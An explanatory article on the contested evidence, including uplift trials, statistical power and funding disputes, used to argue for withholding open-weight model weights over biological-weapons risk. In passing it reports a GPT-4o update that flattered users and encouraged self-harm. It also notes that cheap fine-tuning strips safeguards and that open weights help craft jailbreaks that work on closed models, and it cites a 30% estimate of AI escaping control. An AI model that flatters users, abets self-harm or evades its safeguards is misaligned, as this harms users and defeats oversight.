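# The disputed biosecurity evidence behind calls to restrict open-weight AI models

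## What open-weight release and uplift studies are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2023, some policy writers have argued that developers should not release the most powerful language models (programs that write text in answer to a user's request) in this form, because the models might help someone carry out a biological attack. They drew on a handful of studies from 2023 and 2024 that tested what such models could contribute to planning an attack. Critics replied that the studies lacked proper controls, that policy papers overstated them, and that a single philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), funded much of the work. The dispute is partly about how companies release models and partly about how to run and interpret experiments.

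### Open weights and access through a company's servers

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to compute an output from an input. Training sets their values, and a large model has many billions of them. A company can keep a trained model's weights on its own servers and let people send requests over the internet, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. Alternatively, the company can post the weights for download.

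The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use to releases with unrestricted weights, training data and code. Most models that people loosely call "open source" fall short of that last level. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licence conditions and without the training code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore uses "open-weight" for any model whose parameters the public can download, whatever else the developer withholds.

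Many people want the weights for ordinary reasons. Some research into how models work requires direct access to the parameters. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines and keep patient records on site. Developers can adapt a model to a minority language or a specialised job by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A rule against release would leave all of these users worse off, so it matters how good the evidence for such a rule is.

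The main difficulty with releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them.

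After release, the developer also by default sees none of the requests people send to the model, whether it runs on a personal computer or on rented cloud machines (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). A company that serves a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off an account.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Users of closed models sometimes find prompts that get round them, but anyone who holds a model's weights can alter the model itself until the safeguards no longer work. But the largest models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from the most capable open-weight models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

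### Uplift and marginal risk

A model that answers a dangerous question may add little danger, because the same answer may be easy to find with a web search. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, apply the idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They define CBRN uplift as the ability a non-expert gains from the model beyond what public tools alone provide, and stress that eliciting harmful text from a model does not measure uplift.

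Suppose, for example, that researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps novices plan the repair of an old tractor engine. They give 20 novices the chatbot and the web, and mechanics judge that 10 of them have written a plan that would work. The researchers also recruit an internet-only control group of 20 novices who have the web but no chatbot. If 10 of this group also write a workable plan, the chatbot has added nothing, but if only 1 does, the chatbot has raised the success rate from 5% to 50%. Without the control group, the researchers couldn't tell these two cases apart, because the chatbot group's score is the same in both.

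The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike to begin with, so researchers assign people to them at random. The trial can still go wrong if the control group gets help from AI. Search engines now include AI answers in their results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that people in the control group may also use commercial chatbots after hours. Either kind of help narrows the gap between the groups and makes the model look less helpful than it was. Some researchers respond by asking the control group to use only the sort of online resources that existed in 2023. This measures AI's contribution more cleanly, but it arguably gives a less realistic picture of what an attacker without the model under test would have today.

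Writers do not all use "uplift" in this sense, so it can refer to different measurements in different documents. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has sometimes used it to mean an improvement from one version of a model to the next.

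Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk, the broader concept, as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already allow. This definition contains two baselines. A trial that compares a chatbot with the web shows what the chatbot adds to the web, but not what releasing the weights adds, because a closed model might have given the same person the same help. Using uplift to argue for restricting open weights therefore also requires showing how much misuse closed models' safeguards and monitoring would have prevented.

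The choice of baseline can also hide a trend. If each new model raises the novices' success rate by 3 percentage points, every release looks harmless compared with the one before, but ten releases raise the rate by 30 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions about judging releases one at a time.

### Chance and the size of a study

Suppose the tractor trial has a less clear result, and 10 of 20 novices succeed with the chatbot while 6 of 20 succeed with the web alone. A few unusually handy people in one group could have produced that difference of 20 percentage points.

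A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the chatbot had no effect. Here a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance alone would produce such a gap in roughly one trial in five. People often misread this as a 20% probability that the chatbot is useless. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter one of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect.

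A confidence interval is usually more informative. It gives a range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true difference. For the tractor trial, the interval runs from about 10 points worse with the chatbot to about 50 points better, so the result is compatible with the chatbot slightly hindering novices or helping them a great deal.

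Researchers call this a null result. It means they found no statistically detectable difference, which is weaker than showing that no difference exists. How much weaker depends on the study's statistical power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the chatbot truly raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, a trial with 20 people in each group has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To have a four-in-five chance, the researchers would need a little over 90 people in each group. If the true increase is only from 30% to 40%, they would need more than 350 in each group.

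Few biosecurity studies come near such numbers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot trial with a common but complex laboratory procedure, states that it was too small to yield significant results. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the differences in score found in the early studies could have been significant with many more participants. That is correct, but the differences might also have shrunk, so an underpowered study gives little support to either side.

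The usual thresholds for statistical significance guard against false alarms. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) argues that in tests of large language models (LLMs) for dangerous capabilities, a missed effect may be far worse than a false alarm. This is a reason to run larger studies and look at the whole confidence interval, but not to treat a null result as a positive one.

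### Planning, laboratory work and withheld details

When Walsh wrote in March 2024, researchers had no reported case of biological misuse involving AI to study. They had instead tested parts of the problem, such as whether people could find relevant information or write a plan. Some of these tests were red-team studies, in which researchers play the attackers to test a system.

Turning even a good plan into a biological weapon would take a wet lab (a laboratory for hands-on work with biological material) and people with the practical skill to use it. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported the view of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She argued that such work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot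 easily write down, and that this matters especially in biology because the raw material is so fragile. OpenAI likewise cautioned that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat, and that its own test did not cover physical construction.

Others think this barrier is overrated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and to past efforts to document technical work with viruses. They conclude that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. The Norwegian case concerns chemistry, so it does not directly address the difficulty of working with fragile living material, but it shows that a determined individual can sometimes do more than specialists expect. Only laboratory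 trials can settle how far written advice substitutes for practice, and the studies of 2023 and early 2024 involved no laboratory work.

Those studies also leave out many details as information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, wrote that they had tried to give enough detail for policy discussion while disclosing nothing that could empower malicious actors. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...*, blacked out the key items on the checklist they used to judge their participants' progress. OpenAI withheld its list of tasks and its scoring rubric.

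The caution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking which of the withheld items were already easy to find online, which is what critics want to know. It can also keep studies small. OpenAI limited its number of participants partly to avoid exposing more people to sensitive material, and this reduced the test's statistical power.

### Timeline, June 2023 to January 2024

- **June 2023:** Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) posted *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*
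- **16 October 2023:** RAND published its interim report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, with the subtitle *A Red-Team Approach*.
- **October 2023:** Gopal and colleagues posted their paper on releasing model weights.
- **30 October 2023:** US President Joseph Biden issued an executive order that required companies deploying the most advanced AI tools to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons.
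- **25 January 2024:** RAND announced its final report, by Mouton and colleagues, in the newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).
- **31 January 2024:** OpenAI published its early-warning study.

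## The case for withholding some model weights

The people who argued for restriction in 2023 were mostly worried about models that did not yet exist. Several of them accepted that the open-weight models of the day posed little biological risk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable model can tutor people without specialist training through much of the work of planning a biological attack.
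2. Safeguards do not survive the release of a model's weights.
3. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public.
4. A single pandemic could do more harm than many open releases do good.

If all four hold, developers should withhold the weights of any model capable enough to be such a tutor, even if it reliably refuses harmful requests after training.

Gopal and colleagues, a group around the biologist Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argue that a model can tutor non-experts by sparing them a search through many sources, explaining difficult papers and helping them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. They do not claim that models supply information people cannot find elsewhere, but they argue that ease affects what people attempt. They cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza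 virus, and they fear that a good enough tutor would enable people without those skills to assemble one.

One of the co-authors defended this premise in a reply to *Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023). The co-author asked whether people who are confident that language models won't help with bioweapons would also bet on their having almost no effect on pharmaceutical or general biological research over the next three to ten years. The challenge is fair because much biological knowledge is useful for both research and weapons. But even if models do affect research, that would only show that their effect on weapons is probably above zero, since a model could be very useful to a professional with a laboratory without helping a novice much.

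The premise about safeguards rests largely on cost. Gopal and colleagues estimated that an individual would need $3 million to $6 million of rented computing power to train the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, but the fine-tuning that produced an uncensored variant cost about $200. Public weights may also weaken other companies' safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, cites research in which access to open weights helped produce prompts that also worked against closed models.

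A developer that finds a problem after release can publish a safer version, but Seger and colleagues doubt that this helps much. Updates to ordinary software usually benefit the user, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. They also doubt that AI will repeat the experience of open-source software, where publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers. Automatic updates can often fix software flaws quickly and completely, but the same may not be true of flaws in a large model. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance between attackers and defenders will vary from model to model.

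The last premise is that the harm could be large. Gopal and colleagues note that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. They compare powerful models to nuclear reactors, which societies do not open to everyone even though outside tinkering might improve them.

An unstated fifth premise is that an attacker could not get the same tutoring from a closed model. Gopal and colleagues call closed models safe only as long as developers monitor their use, fix new weaknesses and prevent harmful modification.

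### Anthropic's forecast of two to three years

Gopal and colleagues wrote that openly releasing current models "arguably" did not yet do more harm than good, but that releasing future models would. The best-known forecast of when that would happen came from Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, and the company published a summary of the underlying work the next day.

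Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who probed a version of the company's model without the monitoring applied to the public version. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most of the areas studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with internet access alone, and could enable some tasks the person could not otherwise do. It called both effects "likely small today" but expected they might become serious risks in two to three years rather than five or more. It reported that training changes and output filters reduced harmful answers, but warned that bad actors might get round such measures by adapting openly available weights.

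In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei told senators that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that models at the time could fill in some of these steps "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place. He recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, and listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way AI systems could reach the wrong hands.

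At a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-108*), Amodei described the risks of the open models already available as "relatively limited" and said he was not sure he objected to them. He was more worried about where open models were heading, and he wanted the committee to challenge advocates of open release to make safeguards that are harder to remove. He urged Congress to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

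Amodei presented these findings without data, at what he called "a very coarse level of detail", and offered senators private briefings. In their essay, 1a3orn objected that outsiders could not tell what "small" meant, how confident Anthropic was, or whether the experts had spent a comparable 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online. 1a3orn accepted Anthropic's statements as some evidence, but too little to base policy on.

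The reply is that publishing the details would be dangerous. Anthropic called them "highly sensitive", and the co-author who answered 1a3orn thought it bad practice to explain on a public forum why harmful work might be easier than people think. That is a good reason to withhold the questions and the model's answers, but a weaker one for withholding the number of experts, the scoring method or the overall scores, which would not necessarily help an attacker. OpenAI published scores from its own study six months later while keeping its tasks secret.

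Secrecy does not explain another problem with the evidence. Anthropic listed a comparison between models and a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so its claim about speeding up work relative to the internet seems to have rested on expert judgement rather than measurement. The experts may well have been right, but the forecast extrapolated from a starting point that nobody had publicly measured. Anthropic later reported on small controlled studies. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes one in which a newer model gave novices some uplift, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

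### What the proponents wanted done

Proposals ranged from ending large open releases to delaying each one. When asked about threats to elections at the Senate hearing, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested as an immediate fix that companies avoid releasing more large pretrained models. He later made a narrower request for the government to define dangerous systems and for careful evaluation before each release.

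Gopal and colleagues preferred to make developers pay for the risk. They expected that under the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, the developer would probably escape liability for a pandemic that a modified model had helped to cause. It would fall instead on whoever had removed the safeguards, who might be impossible to identify. They proposed a rule modelled on nuclear power, where the owner of a plant is responsible for damage regardless of fault:

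- Legislators would define a catastrophe by deaths, economic damage or both, for example as some fraction of the toll of COVID-19.
- A developer whose weights became public would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly. This would cover theft and leaks as well as deliberate release.
- Developers would have to insure themselves against this liability, with severe criminal penalties for those who did not. Legislators could cap the amount.
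- Premiums would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to cover.

This scheme is attractive because legislators would not have to decide how to test models. Insurers charge more when they are uncertain, so developers would have a reason to pay for thorough independent evaluations.

A commenter on 1a3orn's essay objected that mandatory insurance amounts to a ban, and that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented almost all open-source software. The comparison with software isn't quite fair, because the scheme would exempt anything that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. The objection is much stronger for a model that could help cause a pandemic. An insurer would have to charge at least the expected damage, which the estimate discussed below puts at $100 billion a year or more across all such models, so nobody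 would release one unless legislators set a low cap.

Seger and colleagues took a more procedural approach. Their paper makes five recommendations:

1. Everyone involved, governments included, should accept that open release will be too dangerous for certain very capable models, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before deciding, including what others could do with the model by fine-tuning it.
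3. They should consider alternatives, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which components of a model are safe to publish, and when.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

They see liability as a complement to regulation. Courts may struggle to establish who caused the harm when a malicious stranger has intervened, and they act only after the harm is done, whereas regulators can stop a release in advance. But regulation costs more to comply with, and the industry may capture the regulator. They also acknowledge that companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

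The paper says it is "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough for extreme risks. In a later footnote to its first recommendation, it adds that its authors do not claim existing models are already too risky and make no prediction about the next generation. The two statements are compatible, since one can prepare for something without predicting it, but a policymaker who missed the footnote could easily take the warning to be firmer than intended.

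Some proposals were milder still. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* favours letting open models trail the best closed ones by a year or two, to give the world time to prepare. If open models came close to catching up, developers would have to wait a set period before releasing weights, while others used the model to improve their defences. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, urged governments to work out faster which risks matter most and what adequate testing would involve.

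### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Whether any of these measures does more good than harm depends on how likely a pandemic is and how many people it would kill. In a 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological weapons. He guessed that releasing the weights of such models would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody released them and closed models had good safeguards.

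Greenblatt put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million, and thought that open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Taking 0.1% exactly gives:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

That is less than a third of the headline figure. With pandemics the size of COVID-19, reaching 100,000 would require an added risk of about 0.33% a year, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". The post does not show the rest of its calculation, but it names two assumptions that could explain the difference. The first is that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases account for much of the average. The second is that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do.

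A small chance of a much deadlier pandemic can be enough to close the gap. Suppose that nine in ten of these pandemics would kill 30 million people and one in ten would kill 300 million. The average toll would be 57 million, so an added risk of 0.175% a year would mean about 100,000 expected deaths a year. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much of the estimate can depend on disasters worse than any recent one. Deaths "in expectation" are an average over possible outcomes, and at that level of risk a decade would most likely pass with no such pandemic.

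Other estimates give a sense of the uncertainty. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the effect of AI that enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This increase in probability is larger than Greenblatt's, but the figures imply only about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

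*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities. That increase means 1,200 extra expected deaths a year if each epidemic only just reaches the threshold, and 360,000 if each is as deadly as COVID-19. Greenblatt's figure is well within this range, but this supports it only weakly because the range is so wide. Greenblatt's estimate and the experts' both cover the effect of AI capabilities in general, not the part that comes from releasing weights.

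The risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would justify probabilities this low.

If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that releasing a model's weights, rather than offering the same model through a company's servers, brings ordinary benefits that large, and so judged release harmful on these grounds alone.

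He still thought that releasing models at this level was probably worth it. He saw a greater danger in much more powerful AI systems escaping human control, which he gave roughly a 30% chance. He argued that open weights help outside researchers study how to prevent this, and that they make the public more aware of what AI can do. In June 2025, he thought it quite plausible that several deployed closed models had already reached the threshold. He would not campaign for the release of such models, given the likely deaths, but he also thought people mainly worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against it.

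Readers can accept Greenblatt's estimate of deaths and still reject this verdict. He wrote that the deaths would probably not be worth it if he expected the world to handle later risks competently, and one commenter saw little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models. Greenblatt also expected open release to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly accelerate the development of new bioweapons. In the meantime, he wanted developers to filter virology out of the training data of open models, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He also wanted governments to require much better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which he thought could remove most of the risk.

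## The case that weak studies served a decision already made

Critics of these proposals mostly attacked the evidence. The fullest attack is *Propaganda or Science*, which 1a3orn posted in November 2023. 1a3orn took the paper by Seger and colleagues as a sample of the field and checked every reference in it on biological risk. The essay concludes that none of them gives good evidence for restricting open models, and that together they create an illusion of support. In the comments, 1a3orn added that the essay was mainly a critique of the existing argument for a ban, and that a direct case for open release would have looked different.

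### Two tests for the evidence

1a3orn sets two tests for any argument for banning open models because of bioweapons. The principle of substitution requires evidence that language models can or will provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. For example, there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopedia explains it too. The blocker principle requires evidence that lacking this information significantly hinders attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

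The first principle depends on how "easily" is interpreted. 1a3orn would count another source as a substitute if it were only slightly inconvenient to use. One commenter replied that small inconveniences matter more than this suggests. A co-author of the study by Gopal and colleagues argued that a model is less like a reference book than a cheap expert who can explain the finer points of an experiment. These claims are about how much a model helps, which only a comparison with an internet-only control group can settle.

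1a3orn also suggests that a closed chatbot could substitute for an open-weight model. Someone who wants to learn biotechnology can ask a model with safeguards innocent questions while reading virology papers. 1a3orn doubts that an attacker who can't rephrase a question to sound innocent could make a weapon with any model's help.

On the blocker principle, *Propaganda or Science* cites a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, who argued that developing a working weapon is far harder than learning the basics. The co-author replied that a tutor can help with practical work too, by answering the questions a newcomer to a laboratory would otherwise ask a senior student. They also thought community laboratories showed that materials and equipment are easier to get than people assume.

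Better-known critics relied on the same two ideas. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the research group Google Brain, addressed bioweapons in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum. He wrote that a chatbot can advise an athlete to find a good coach and train hard, but that winning an Olympic medal remains very difficult. He added that most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think making a bioweapon would remain hard even with AI.

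Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used both arguments in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that a growing number of studies seemed to show that a language model does not help someone who already has a search engine and a library. He added that instructions are a small part of the work, and that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen before they got one to work. LeCun read too much into the studies, because the few controlled ones were too small to rule out a substantial effect.

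The blocker principle is sound, but 1a3orn's illustration of it is misleading. If missing knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty, 1a3orn writes, then a model can remove only that 0.1%. This treats difficulties as if they add up, whereas an attacker has to get past every one of them. Suppose that 1 in 10 would-be attackers can produce a sound plan and that 1 in 100 of those can carry it out:

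0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If a chatbot gets half of them through the planning stage, the chance of success becomes:

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The risk is five times higher even though laboratory work is still the harder step. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people who need help with the plan are likely to be worse than average at laboratory work. But it shows that critics who point to a bigger obstacle also need to establish that nearly everyone who could get past it already has the knowledge.

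Ng himself recommends this method of listing the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. He works through an example for human extinction but gives no numbers for bioweapons, which he says we still need to understand in more detail. As an early warning, he expects AI to let drug companies produce many cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a poorly funded group create dangerous organisms. That may hold for new organisms, but the warning could come too late if someone copies a known one, because copying requires no invention and a new drug must go through years of trials.

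### Research that could not have reassured anyone

The most serious charge in *Propaganda or Science* is that the research could never have found open models to be safe. Apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, 1a3orn can find no process behind the citations that might have led to that conclusion. Observations are evidence for a claim only if they are more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. An exercise with no control group will find that a chatbot gives out worrying information whether that information is new or would turn up in a search.

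Taken literally, the charge is a little too strong, because an uncontrolled exercise could still reassure people if the model proved useless. But even that result might not have changed the conclusion of Gopal and colleagues, because they planned to represent future models by extrapolating from current performance towards greater completeness and accuracy. Although none of their participants obtained everything needed, Gopal and colleagues concluded that future models would provide it.

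The co-author who replied to 1a3orn accepted part of this criticism. The co-author agreed that the exercise did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, and that the team might have made its argument without it. But policy audiences often fail to see that models can help non-experts, and the co-author thought this point would have been less clear to them if the paper had reported only what experts could get from the model. So the exercise served at least partly to illustrate something the researchers already believed, which is legitimate provided readers do not mistake the illustration for a test.

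1a3orn also attacks Gopal and colleagues' argument that models are dangerous because they make existing information easier to use. If nobody had invented effective web search until 2020, worried biologists could have replaced "LLMs" with "Google search" in the paragraph that makes this argument. They would have written that search spares people the trouble of going through printed journals, and that ease affects behaviour. Most people would not conclude from this that governments should outlaw search engines.

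The comparison shows that the argument is too broad as it stands, since it applies to any tool that makes learning easier. One commenter who favoured open models similarly noted that a weapons laboratory also needs electric lighting and paper, and wanted evidence that AI is more useful for making bioweapons than for other things. Another thought the more relevant question was whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. One important difference between web search and open weights is that a search company can filter its results later.

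A SecureBio employee whose work Open Philanthropy funded replied that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share. In 1a3orn's view, an organisation that wants laws based on secret information has to be above reproach in everything it does publish. 1a3orn said such an organisation should explain how it thinks models contribute to the overall risk, say in advance what would count as evidence that they do not, and invite trusted critics to work on the research and pay them. The employee liked these proposals but doubted that secrecy was so unusual, since laws on spying and nuclear secrets often rest on classified intelligence.

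RAND's trial is the best counterexample to the idea that no study in the field could have produced a reassuring result. Before the results came out, 1a3orn criticised its design for barring participants from using printed material. A model has probably learned from textbooks, so the groups with a chatbot would have had a partial substitute for the missing books, which the internet-only groups lacked. This should have made the chatbot look more useful than it was, but RAND reported a null result.

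### Five claims and who makes them

The critics' case combines five claims, each a more serious accusation than the one before:

1. **The studies are weak.** Readers can check this from the designs.
2. **Policy papers overstate the studies.** Checking this means comparing each statement with its source.
3. **The papers cite one another, so a few results look like many.** Checking this means tracing the references.
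4. **The funder shaped the research.** A list of grants is not enough. Critics would have to show that the money changed what researchers studied or reported.
5. **Safety is a pretext.** This needs evidence about people's motives.

Proving one of these claims does little to prove the next. Researchers can describe a weak study accurately, and policy writers can then exaggerate its findings out of carelessness. People in a small field cite each other because few others work on the subject. A funder may simply choose researchers who already share its worries.

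In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn argues firmly that the studies are weak, that policy papers overstate them, and that a surprising number of citations lead back to a single bad experiment. 1a3orn also offers two hypotheses about the motives of the funder, Open Philanthropy. It may have been sincerely curious but, through an oversight, paid for experiments that could not answer the question. Or it may have wanted research scientific enough to cite in papers already meant to argue for a ban. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie between the two, and later accepted a commenter's account that involved less deliberate intent. Neither hypothesis implies that the fear of pandemics is insincere.

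Some of the people 1a3orn criticised accepted the milder claims. A co-author of the paper by Seger and colleagues wrote that the essay made valid criticisms of the biological literature and of how strongly the paper had stated its case. The co-author objected, however, to 1a3orn's reason for choosing the paper, which was that many AI policy people had praised it. All four people 1a3orn named as praising it were among its authors.

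Journalists sometimes exaggerated too. The Decoder's *Open-source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds* reported that several participants in the exercise by Gopal and colleagues came very close to their goal, but according to the paper, only one did.

A critic can make the milder claims without accusing anyone of bad faith. According to Nita Farahany's summary, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho complains that policymakers often cite an exercise in which MIT students used AI to look into bioweapons, although the students found information that was already on Wikipedia. He objects to weak evidence and how people use it, and the summary includes nothing about funders or motives.

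Ng goes further in his letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), where he wrote that some companies, nonprofits and individuals were exaggerating AI risks, and that this "creates cover" for rules that would hamper open source. In his Senate statement, he listed their incentives: large companies want to avoid competing with open software, nonprofits need to raise funds, and individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. He also said that some people who promote these fears are sincere, so he accuses only some of them of using safety as a pretext. His argument is about AI risk in general, and he does not discuss any of the biosecurity studies.

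LeCun makes the accusation more directly, but against particular people. In posts from October 2023 that DailyAI reproduced, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the industry it is meant to control. He wrote only that the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun called the bioweapon and cybersecurity dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press.

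In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, also accused Anthropic of running a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He repeated the charge in 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

These critics show that some companies would profit from restrictions, but not why those companies' leaders support them. Judging motives by profit would also count against LeCun, who was working for a company that released open-weight models when he wrote his posts. The pretext claim also fits the academic researchers poorly. Gopal and colleagues describe themselves as makers of open-source software and say they "profoundly regret" their findings. A warning may be correct even if the company giving it has selfish reasons for doing so.

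### Present models and future ones

Defenders of the research replied that the argument concerned future models. One commenter wrote that nobody serious was claiming that current systems posed a significant biological risk. Seger and colleagues direct their advice at "highly capable" models, defined as those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction between current and future models.

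But the distinction was easy to miss. One of the paper's defenders regretted that it defined "highly capable" only on page six. Another commenter reported that one of the Llama 2 study's authors had recently claimed that releasing the model had already harmed everyone on Earth.

1a3orn's main answer was that the policy demands were for the present. Seger and colleagues may have been making factual claims about models indefinitely far in the future, but they told developers and policymakers to "implement measures now". 1a3orn argued that their footnote disclaiming any prediction about the next generation, read literally, reduced their first recommendation to the undisputed advice that developers should not release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. The footnote also gave no reason for the specific proposals that followed, such as government guidance on when release is acceptable.

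Preparing early for a future danger is reasonable, but a forecast needs different evidence from a warning about the present. A single exercise with one model does not show how fast models are improving or how good they would have to be to make an attack much more likely. Weak evidence would be enough to justify a duty to assess models before release, since that is a relatively light burden, but a ban or a very large liability would need a much better forecast.

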